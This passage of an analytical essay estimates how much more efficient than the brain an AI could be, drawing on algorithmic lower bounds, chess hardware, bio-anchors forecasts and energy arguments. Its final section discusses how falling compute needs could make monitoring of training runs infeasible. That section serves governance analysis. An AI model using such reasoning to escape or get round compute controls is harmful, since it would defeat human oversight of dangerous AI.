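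The character who represents Open Philanthropy in the dialogue raises a better objection. Yudkowsky calls the funder's brain-based estimate meaningless but also says it is too high, and the character asks how he can know which way a meaningless estimate is wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says that the estimate provides very little information, and that he gets a lower answer from his own, unrelated model of AI.

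That concession matters for the first human-level AI that people build, which could need more or less computation than a brain. It matters less for the improvement factor, because an estimate of the minimum based on the brain's own consumption can only be right or too high.

### Knowing a direction without a size

One piece of waste that a designer could remove without reducing the brain's abilities would prove that the improvement factor exceeds one, even if the factor's size remained unknown. Similarly, a passenger whose taxi goes round the same block twice knows that a shorter route exists without knowing the shortest route or how much shorter it is.

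It is also easier to be confident about the direction of the change than about its size, because the improvement factor can't be below one. Suppose someone knows only that the factor lies between 1 and some maximum, and treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. That person can be confident that some improvement is possible without knowing the mechanisms that would produce it.

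| Assumed maximum | Chance that the factor exceeds 1.1 | Chance that it exceeds 100 | Chance that it exceeds a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 98.6% | 33% | 0 |
| 10^12 | 99.7% | 83% | 50% |
| 10^17 | 99.8% | 88% | 65% |

The first column of percentages hardly changes, while the last depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum. Someone can therefore be nearly certain, as Yudkowsky is, that the brain isn't within 10 percent of optimal without any evidence about whether the improvement factor is 50 or 50 million.

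Even the first column, which uses an even spread, assumes that values close to one deserve no extra weight. But evolution might have pushed the brain towards its limit, which would make those values more likely. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the factor is below 2 can't be more than 70 percent confident that it exceeds 100.

### Matrix multiplication

Theoretical computer science offers a fairer test of whether people can guess a minimum, because its problems are defined exactly. One of the most studied is multiplying two square matrices, which are grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The method students learn takes *n*^3 multiplications.

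In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids of numbers with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Larger grids can be split into 2-by-2 grids of blocks, and those blocks split again, with the same saving at every level. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids this way takes about *n*^2.81 multiplications. This showed that the school method was wasteful, but it took another 57 years to find out by how much.

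Researchers call the lowest achievable power of *n* the exponent. It can't be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*^2 numbers. By 2024 they had shown that it is at most about 2.371, and many of them expected the true value to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). They had little to base this on. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

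In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that matrices of complex numbers can be multiplied with an exponent of 9/4. Other researchers soon re-proved the result and extended it to every number system in which division works. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete procedure. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

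The second proof supposes that some method beats 9/4. Applying that method repeatedly would shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, so no such method can exist.

This gives a complete example of what people would need for the brain. By Maier's account, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions at every size, even if additions are free. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, the three relevant numbers are

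$$\text{school: } 1024^3 \approx 1.07 \times 10^9 \qquad \text{Strassen: } 7^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^8 \qquad \text{minimum: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,1024^{9/4} \approx 3.0 \times 10^6$$

Strassen's method, a working example, shows that the school method's improvement factor is at least 3.8. The lower bound shows that the factor is at most about 360. Without a lower bound, the factor would have no known maximum, and studying the school method would not supply one, even though every step of it has been familiar for generations.

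People who expected an exponent of 2 overestimated the savings. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant multipliers, they expected the best method to use a million times fewer operations than the school method, but it uses only about 32,000 times fewer.

Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, thought a recent record of 2.37117 was too ugly to be the final answer, but that 2.25 was pretty enough. In his post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he says it never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. He had expected either a further improvement or a long silence after which he would slowly come to believe it was.

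Gasarch also points out that the proof covers only methods built from the four operations of arithmetic. Nobody has proved the same minimum for circuits that work directly on individual bits, so an exponent of 2 is still possible there. Even for a problem this simple to state, the minimum depends on which operations a method may use, and nobody has agreed on a list of allowed operations for minds.

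### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Experts made the opposite mistake about 3-SAT, a famous logic problem with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of those variables must have the value given. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

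Cleverer methods reduce the work, but for decades the work required by every known method still grew by some fixed factor with each added variable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this growth was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

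OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation in October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

$$2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* works. Anthropic (2026) gave its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies had their results checked by computer.

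The hypothesis had never been proved. Ten years earlier, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds and had to rely on assumptions. He warned that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest of them. Gasarch described the grounds for believing the hypothesis in notes that he wrote two years before the refutation and published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence", and the other grounds were his own opinion.

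The same post covers two similar beliefs that AI overturned in the same month. Experts thought that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero would always take about *n*^2 steps, but Anthropic found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992. The supposed minimum for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network fell from about *n*^3 steps to *n*^2.9995.

These experts were wrong that no improvement was possible, but so far they have been almost right about the amount of work required. Ignoring constants, the new exponent saves less than 2 percent of the work on a list of a billion numbers and less than 1 percent on a network of a million points. Yudkowsky could instead be right that an improvement on the brain exists but wrong about its size.

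Some expert guesses were right. During the same autumn, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Gasarch had hoped was true. They also proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P differs from NP. People also remember surprises better than confirmations. But specialists who had studied exactly defined problems for decades still made large errors in both directions, and guesses about the minimum for general intelligence are based on much less knowledge.

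### Growth rates and actual costs

These theorems are about how the work grows as a problem gets larger, which can be very different from the work needed to solve a problem of ordinary size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm with the best growth rate stops trying every possibility only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

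The algorithm is therefore useless on any computer, although it refutes the hypothesis. The programs that solve such puzzles in practice use conflict-driven clause learning, a method that learns from each dead end. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever outperform this method.

The lower bound for matrices behaves similarly. Markus Bläser had already shown that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs at least about 2.5*n*^2 multiplications. With 1,024 rows, the 2026 bound is only 13 percent higher, and it lowers the largest possible improvement on the school method from a factor of about 410 to 360. With a million rows, the largest possible improvement falls from a factor of 400,000 to about 63,000.

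A human mind has a fixed range of abilities and doesn't come in ever larger sizes. Finding its improvement factor requires knowing the actual minimum resources needed for that range, including constant factors. A theorem about growth rates might not help at all, even if someone found a way to state one for intelligence.

The events of 2026 weaken one part of the argument by showing that lower bounds can be found quickly, even where experts weren't looking for them. Gasarch compares his surprise with the ancient problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure it was impossible but had no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

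A lower bound on the computation needed for intelligence would require an exact statement of the task. A researcher could choose a particular test and prove that no program can pass it with less than a certain amount of computation, but the result would be only as general as the test.

### Chess on old computers

Chess provides a measured improvement factor. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone judging by that machine would have thought champion-level chess needed a supercomputer.

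In 2020 Hippke tested how much of that hardware a modern program would have needed. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the chess program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 486 processor, a home-computer chip from 1994. Hippke put the gain from better methods at two orders of magnitude, equal to about ten years of hardware progress. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives two to three orders of magnitude. Stockfish's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, was about 3,400 on 2020 hardware and about 3,000 on a typical home computer from 1997.

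Nobody could have calculated this gain in 1997 by studying Deep Blue. Hippke could measure it because other people had since written a better program. The figure is still only a lower bound, since a future program might play as well on a slower chip. Although anyone can read Stockfish's code, nobody has proved how little computation champion-level chess requires.

The experiment also gives a minimum for how much more efficient than the brain a machine could be, but only at chess. The 486 ran at 100 million cycles a second, so it performed at most about 10^8 simple operations a second. If Kasparov's brain did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it used at least about 10 million times as many operations as playing chess at his level requires. But his brain was also seeing and keeping him upright, and it could learn any other game. The chip could do none of this, so the comparison has the same weakness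 as the one about multiplying decimals.

Hippke also predicts that future methods will make today's hardware two to three orders of magnitude more effective. That may be right, but a past gain doesn't show how much more can be gained, as the list-sorting example showed. Gains also vary with the method. In Hippke's results, chess programs based on neural networks performed worse on slow hardware than Stockfish did.

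### What partial knowledge can establish

One reply to the argument is that people already know a good deal about the question. Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, made this case in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He discusses the upper bound that the Landauer limit sets on the brain's computation. The version he discusses allows about 10^22 erasures a second and at most one FLOP per erasure.

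Kaplan considered this a very loose maximum and compared it to using the world's population as a limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found it a useful answer to people who say that "we really just don't know" how much computation the brain performs.

Converting erasures to FLOP/s depends on how much computing a brain could do for each bit it erases. Kaplan expected roughly one operation per bit. A system that did much more would have to be nearly reversible, and he thought that large, warm objects almost never are. Brain cells use strong signals to overcome noise, which produces heat. They also rely on molecules spreading out at random, which is irreversible because it increases entropy.

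Another reason he doubted that neurons do a lot of hidden computing was that they are similar across species, including simple animals with very few of them. Anyone who thinks each neuron contains a powerful computer would have to explain when that computer evolved and what those animals used it for.

This reasoning is persuasive, and it needs no detailed theory of thought. But it limits only the top of the fraction, the amount that the brain uses. To get a maximum for the improvement factor, we also need a minimum for the bottom. Suppose, very generously, that an ideal mind needed only one operation for each word it spoke. At 200 words a minute, that is 3.3 operations a second, and the factor could be no more than

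$$\frac{10^{22}}{3.3} \approx 3 \times 10^{21}$$

Every published estimate for computation is well below this maximum. Better neuroscience could reduce the 10^22 to about 10^15, but the maximum would still be about 3 × 10^14. Most of the uncertainty is about how little computation a mind could need, and studying the brain in more detail does little to reduce it.

### AI systems as working examples

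Another reply is that the brain is no longer the only example of general intelligence. When Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue in 2021, no machine came close to matching people across a wide range of mental work. AI systems can now do much of that work, and anyone who knows how they are built can count their operations exactly.

A language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. If a model with a trillion parameters produced 200 words a minute, at two tokens per word, it would use

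$$2 \times 10^{12} \times \frac{400}{60} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is about 75 times the model's. If the model could do everything a person can, the improvement factor for computation would be at least 75. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would raise the factor.

The number 75 is uncertain because Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives anything from 0.8 to 7,500. It also matters how much a model reasons before it answers. A model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning, unseen by the user, for every token of its answer needs more computation than Carlsmith's central figure if it still has to answer at the speed of speech.

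The larger problem is the condition that the model can do everything a person can. Current models still lack some human abilities, such as learning permanently from each day's experience. Adding more specialised programs wouldn't supply all the missing abilities, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn tasks nobody has listed, which a collection of programs for known tasks doesn't have.

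Working examples are the most promising way to learn more about the improvement factor. Each time someone builds a fully competent system that uses fewer resources than the last one, the proven minimum for the factor rises, and it can't fall again unless the estimate for the brain changes. But these systems will never establish a maximum. If engineers went 20 years without finding an improvement, that would be the same kind of evidence that people once had for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

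### Probabilities without a derivation

The most practical reply is that people have to make decisions before they have proof. A funder choosing how much to spend on more efficient AI has to act as if some sizes of gain are more likely than others. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character says that a Bayesian, someone who expresses beliefs as probabilities, has to get a probability distribution from somewhere.

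Yudkowsky admits that his own behaviour implies probabilities, whether or not he writes them down. But he objects to treating a calculation as their source when its inputs are guesses. He would rather people called such probabilities intuitive and didn't expect them to be very good.

He also denies that an unsure person should automatically move towards someone else's published range. His example is a forecast with a median of 50,000 years until human-level AI. It implies about 99 percent confidence that human-level AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, even though it looks humble because it is so spread out. Wide ranges for the improvement factor can mislead in the same way. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over 17 orders of magnitude is claiming to be 94 percent sure that the factor exceeds 10.

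Probabilities can therefore still be useful despite this argument, but they should reflect how uncertainty builds up. Suppose that the total gain is the product of three separate gains, each probably between 10 and 10,000, a range of three orders of magnitude. Multiplying the three low figures together and the three high ones together gives a range from 10^3 to 10^12, or nine orders of magnitude. This range is right only if the errors move together, so that when one gain is near the bottom of its range, the others are too.

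If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their orders of magnitude, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the sum of their squares. For bell-shaped uncertainties, the width of the combined range is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} \approx 5.2\ \text{orders of magnitude}$$

The total gain would then probably lie between about 10^4.9 and 10^10.1. More generally, if each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the range is 3√(3 + 6ρ) orders of magnitude wide. That is 7.3 orders of magnitude for a correlation of 0.5 and the full nine for a correlation of 1.

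Errors in estimates about the brain are probably correlated. If evolution optimizes better than people think, the brain's hardware, methods and way of learning are all likely to be closer to the limit of efficiency than people expect. But some errors cancel. Someone who overestimates the number of operations a brain performs per second by a factor of ten will underestimate the energy per operation by the same factor, because the two multiply to about 20 watts.

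By the same calculation, research would help most by reducing the largest uncertainty. Measuring one of the three gains exactly would shrink the range for independent errors only from 5.2 orders of magnitude to 4.2. If one gain is uncertain by eight orders of magnitude and the other two by one each, the total is uncertain by 8.1, so eliminating both smaller uncertainties would barely reduce the total. One uncertainty also dominates, though less strongly, in the seven guesses behind the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude. Their combined range is about ten orders of magnitude wide if the errors move together and five if they are independent, and the guess about training data alone accounts for four.

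Anyone who uses such a distribution should also avoid relying on its average. If every order of magnitude from 1 to 10^12 is equally likely, the median factor is a million but the average is about 36 billion, because the largest values outweigh all the others. Lowering the assumed maximum from 10^12 to 10^11 cuts the average by a factor of nine but the median by only a factor of three. A decision based on the average therefore depends mostly on the assumed maximum.

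## How forecasts built on comparisons with the brain have fared

Some forecasters have used the brain to predict when, or whether, machines will match people. They had to estimate how much computation or energy the brain uses, how efficient a machine would be compared with it, and how quickly computing would improve. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil assumed that a machine would need as much computation as a brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his figures, assumed that it would need somewhat more. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) assumed that it would need vastly more energy than a brain. Their paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, was an earlier version of *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*.

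| Forecast | Machine's assumed efficiency compared with a brain | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Equal, at 10^13 operations a second | Human-level AI around 2010 | The hardware arrived early but the AI didn't |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Equal, at 2 × 10^16 operations a second | Brain-level computing for $1,000 in 2023 | $1,000 bought about 400 times too little |
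| Cotra, 2020 | 10 times worse to run, at least 10,000 times worse to train | Even odds of transformative AI by 2052 | Open, but newer forecasts are mostly earlier |
| Stiefel and Coggan, 2023 | 2.7 × 10^14 times worse in energy | Energy use will prevent superintelligence | Open, but AI needs far less energy than they assumed |

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, says they reached it in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator performed about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002. The dialogue's imaginary Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay human-level AI by only about 7 years. That would move the date from 2010 to 2017, when no machine was close to matching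 people across a wide range of mental work.

Moravec's hardware trend was sound, so his mistake was in the step from hardware to AI. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly have improved his forecast, because the supercomputer Roadrunner reached Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. A bigger problem is that Moravec's figure was for running a mind, not for training one. A computer that could only just keep up with a brain and learned as efficiently as a child would need about thirty years to train a mind. Its programmers would also have to know which learning method to use.

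Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Two hundred a second is close to a neuron's maximum firing rate rather than its average, and the total is 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale for $1,600 in late 2022 and performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 operations a second.

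The shortfall is 400-fold by Kurzweil's figure for the brain but only 20-fold by Carlsmith's. It would be smaller with low-precision numbers, which the card handles several times faster. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a 20-fold shortfall takes about 11 years to close. So Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices and, by Carlsmith's estimate, overestimated how much computing a brain does. AI systems became able to do much of people's mental work anyway, on expensive hardware that many users share.

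### How Cotra set the efficiency of AI

In her report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. This isn't the same as human-level AI, though Cotra based her estimate of the computation it would need on the brain.

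Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, explains that the main calculation multiplies Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by ten, on the assumption that AI would use computation less efficiently than a brain. Cotra chose this factor after comparing human designs with natural ones, and AI systems with animals that have similar computing power. She judged, for example, that a program that played the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee. Such ratios vary enormously depending on what is measured, as the comparisons of flight and walking showed, so the factor of ten is a judgement.

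A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s would have about 10^15 parameters, by Cotra's assumptions, and trends from existing networks suggested how much data it would need. The result was

$$10^{30} \times H\ \text{FLOP}$$

where *H* is the horizon, roughly the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, *H* might be one second. For running a company it could be years. Cotra used three ranges that together run from one second to a billion, and added three other ways to estimate the training compute.

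Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the medians in the table. The last column divides each by the usual 10^24 FLOP for a human upbringing.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods | Multiple of a human upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 10^4 |
| A brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 10^8 |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10^9 |
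| A brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^10 |
| A brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 10^13 |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10^17 |

The three brain-sized networks got 65 percent of the weight and the human lifetime only 5 percent. Cotra thought the lifetime estimate was too low, partly because things people build usually do worse than nature. Also, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had used about 10^23 FLOP, so if 10^24 were enough, human-level AI was almost within reach. Even the lowest estimate implied that machines were 10,000 times worse than people at turning computation into ability, so the penalty of ten for running a model was a small part of the assumed inefficiency.

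Cotra then estimated when somebody could pay for this. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

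### The revisions and the retrospectives

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the economy. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI could do nearly all AI research by the end of the year. She also expected that by then the best models would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Weeks later, a new model could already do so on tasks of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, posted on the same blog, she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

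Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, attributes most of the error in her original forecast to algorithms. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from better algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold from more spending and cheaper chips. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold, of which 3.0-fold came from algorithms and 3.6-fold from physical computing. The yearly error therefore splits into

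$$\frac{10.7}{3.6} \approx \underbrace{\frac{3.6}{2.8}}_{\text{physical computing}} \times \underbrace{\frac{3.0}{1.3}}_{\text{algorithms}} \approx 1.3 \times 2.3$$

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra had based her trend for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, and she acknowledged that she had researched this part least. Within five years, the error would put effective compute about 230 times above her forecast. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

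Other recent forecasts are mostly earlier than 2052 too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November 2026 that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Ege Erdil is more cautious, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports his median for full automation as 2040. Cotra's 2052 could still be right, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little.

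### What a correct date would prove

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, as the corrected model predicts, that would be some evidence for extrapolating compute, a method that Yudkowsky had dismissed. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten finds that none had done so by 2026. Arrival in 2030 would be very weak evidence for the assumed efficiency, because when computing grows quickly, a large error in efficiency changes the predicted date only a little.

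Cotra's date, for example, would have barely changed if she had assumed that AI would be exactly as efficient as a brain instead of applying a tenfold penalty. A model that needs ten times as much computation to run might need about 100 times as much to train, because it is larger and needs more data. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a factor of 100 takes 3.6 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than two.

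If training compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it would reach about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by 2027 and 2 × 10^33 by 2030. The 2027 figure is well below all of Cotra's estimates for brain-sized networks, and the 2030 figure is between her estimates for short and medium horizons. At this growth rate, moving a forecast by three years changes the compute required by a factor of more than 1,000.

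Rapid growth in computation also explains why such different starting points led to similar dates. Astral Codex Ten expressed unease that four of Cotra's six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the amounts of computation behind them spanned 17 orders of magnitude. If computation grew steadily by 3.6-fold a year, it would cover that whole range in only 31 years. Agreement on a date is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are right.

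A correct date would be even weaker evidence about the size of the improvement factor, because a design far better than the first human-level machine could remain undiscovered. Moravec's failed forecast doesn't show that the factor is small, either, since he may have estimated the hardware correctly without knowing how to use it.

### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

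$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

*E*_brain is 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. *G* is 8 million, their estimate of how many human brains are planning and coordinating for humanity at any time. *s* is the factor by which a superintelligence has to surpass those people, which they set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With *f* at 2.7 × 10^14, the product is 7.8 × 10^22 watts, tens of billions of times the generating capacity of the United States. In their most optimistic version, the superintelligence has to outdo only one person and needs about 10^13 watts, still eight times that capacity.

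The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which comes from a detailed simulation of brain tissue. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, used 270 kilowatts for more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, that is 2.7 gigawatts for 8 hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules. Dividing by the 12 joules that a brain uses in a second gives 6.5 × 10^12, about 40 times less than the paper's figure. Part of the difference comes from an error in the paper, which uses 300,000 seconds for 8 hours instead of about 30,000.

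A much larger problem is that Stiefel and Coggan take a simulation as their standard. They argue that equal intelligence requires equal computation, with no shortcuts, so a machine has to reproduce most of the complexity of living neurons. Machines have since matched people at many mental tasks without reproducing that complexity. At their value of *f*, producing one spoken word would take about 10^15 joules, but the language models that Olin-Ammentorp examined used less energy per word than a human speaker, who uses 6 joules. Even Stiefel and Coggan's most optimistic machine would use about 10^14 joules in ten seconds, as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

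They excluded writing as a limited skill and said that real equivalence requires the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. AI systems still lack some of those abilities, but they now also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so it is much harder to argue that everything impressive they do relies on shortcuts.

The equation gives very different answers with other values. Sharma's figure for AI hardware in real use is 10^12 operations per joule, so a machine that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would use a kilowatt. Keeping Stiefel and Coggan's other assumptions, the total is

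$$1\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}000{,}000 \times 3 = 24\ \text{GW}$$

or 2 percent of American generating capacity. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, it is 2.4 terawatts, twice that capacity. Energy could therefore limit how much superhuman thinking people can afford, but nobody can conclude from these figures that it makes superintelligence impossible.

### Cannell's argument about the pace of progress

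Cannell asked what would happen after machines matched people. If practical hardware could be a million times more energy-efficient than a brain, engineers might keep improving it by that factor after reaching human level. If the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit, most of that gain isn't available, and doing much more computation would require more chips and electricity, which take time to add. Cannell therefore considered it unlikely that an AI could suddenly redesign itself to be vastly more capable on the same hardware.

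Even if Cannell is right about the physics, this conclusion still assumes that the brain's methods leave little room for improvement. A group of AI systems could also improve by sharing what they learn or coordinating better. Kokotajlo pointed out that SpaceX's employees use about as much energy as an equal number of schoolchildren, so energy is a poor measure of what a group can do.

An improvement factor measures how far efficiency could rise, not how quickly anyone will find the improvements, so a large one wouldn't prove that progress will be sudden. Current forecasts of a rapid acceleration rely on other evidence. Lifland and colleagues, for example, start from an estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

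### What a human-level machine would cost to run

Kokotajlo and Byrnes objected that electricity is too cheap to be what holds back human-level AI. Byrnes wrote that a machine could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. For a machine that uses *m* times a brain's power, at a price of *p* dollars per kilowatt-hour, the hourly cost is

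$$0.02\ \text{kW} \times m \times p$$

In the United States in 2026, electricity costs roughly 9 cents a kilowatt-hour for industrial customers and 18 cents for households. If *m* is 1,000, the machine uses 20 kilowatts, which costs $1.80 to $3.60 an hour. Cooling and power conversion could raise this by half, to $2.70 to $5.40. That is still below the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so Byrnes is right. Before cooling, the electricity would cost as much as that wage if the machine used about 4,000 times a brain's power at the industrial price, or 2,000 times at the household price. At a million times, it would cost at least $1,800 an hour, and few jobs would be worth giving to the machine.

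However, Kokotajlo thought electricity made up less than 10 percent of the cost of computing, with most of the rest going on hardware and facilities. If electricity's share is 10 percent, the 20-kilowatt machine costs $18 to $36 an hour before cooling, which is well above the minimum wage but less than many skilled workers earn. A share this small supports the main point of the reply, since a company would save more from cheaper chips than from more efficient ones.

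Cannell largely agreed about single machines in data centres, but made an exception for robots, which have to carry their power with them. A 75-kilowatt-hour battery, about the size of an electric car's, would run a 20-kilowatt computer for less than four hours even if the robot never moved. By his figures, the world's entire electricity output could also run only about 250 million of these computers. That limit would slow further growth, but human-level machines could transform the economy long before there were that many.

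The calculation doesn't use the improvement factor at all. It needs only the power that an actual machine draws, which its owner can measure.

### Controls on training compute

Falling compute requirements also matter to governments that may want to restrict dangerous AI. Barnett describes a system in which states ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The system relies on training being easy to notice. A leading model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

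Better algorithms weaken controls based on compute. A dangerous model might need less compute than the legal threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Eventually, somebody could train such a model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett expects the controls to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train one.

How soon this could happen depends on how far the requirement can fall. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10^26 FLOP to train. A cluster of 100 AI chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months, so the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 100. That would take a little over four years at the lowest published rate of progress (threefold a year) and just over one year at the highest (60-fold a year).

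This possibility is worth taking seriously even without a large improvement factor. A person reaches adult competence on roughly 10^24 FLOP, so that much computation may be enough for a human-level mind even if no design is more efficient than the brain. But the figure could be as high as 10^26, which would leave no room for the required computation to fall. Engineers would also have to discover a learning method as good as a child's.

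The improvement factor matters more for the single graphics card. At 10^14 FLOP/s, a card performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so training a human-level mind on it in that time would require a method about 300 times more efficient than human learning, and nobody knows whether one exists. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point at which control becomes impossible until they have passed it. He recommends acting early, and expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require limits on research into better algorithms as well as on chips.
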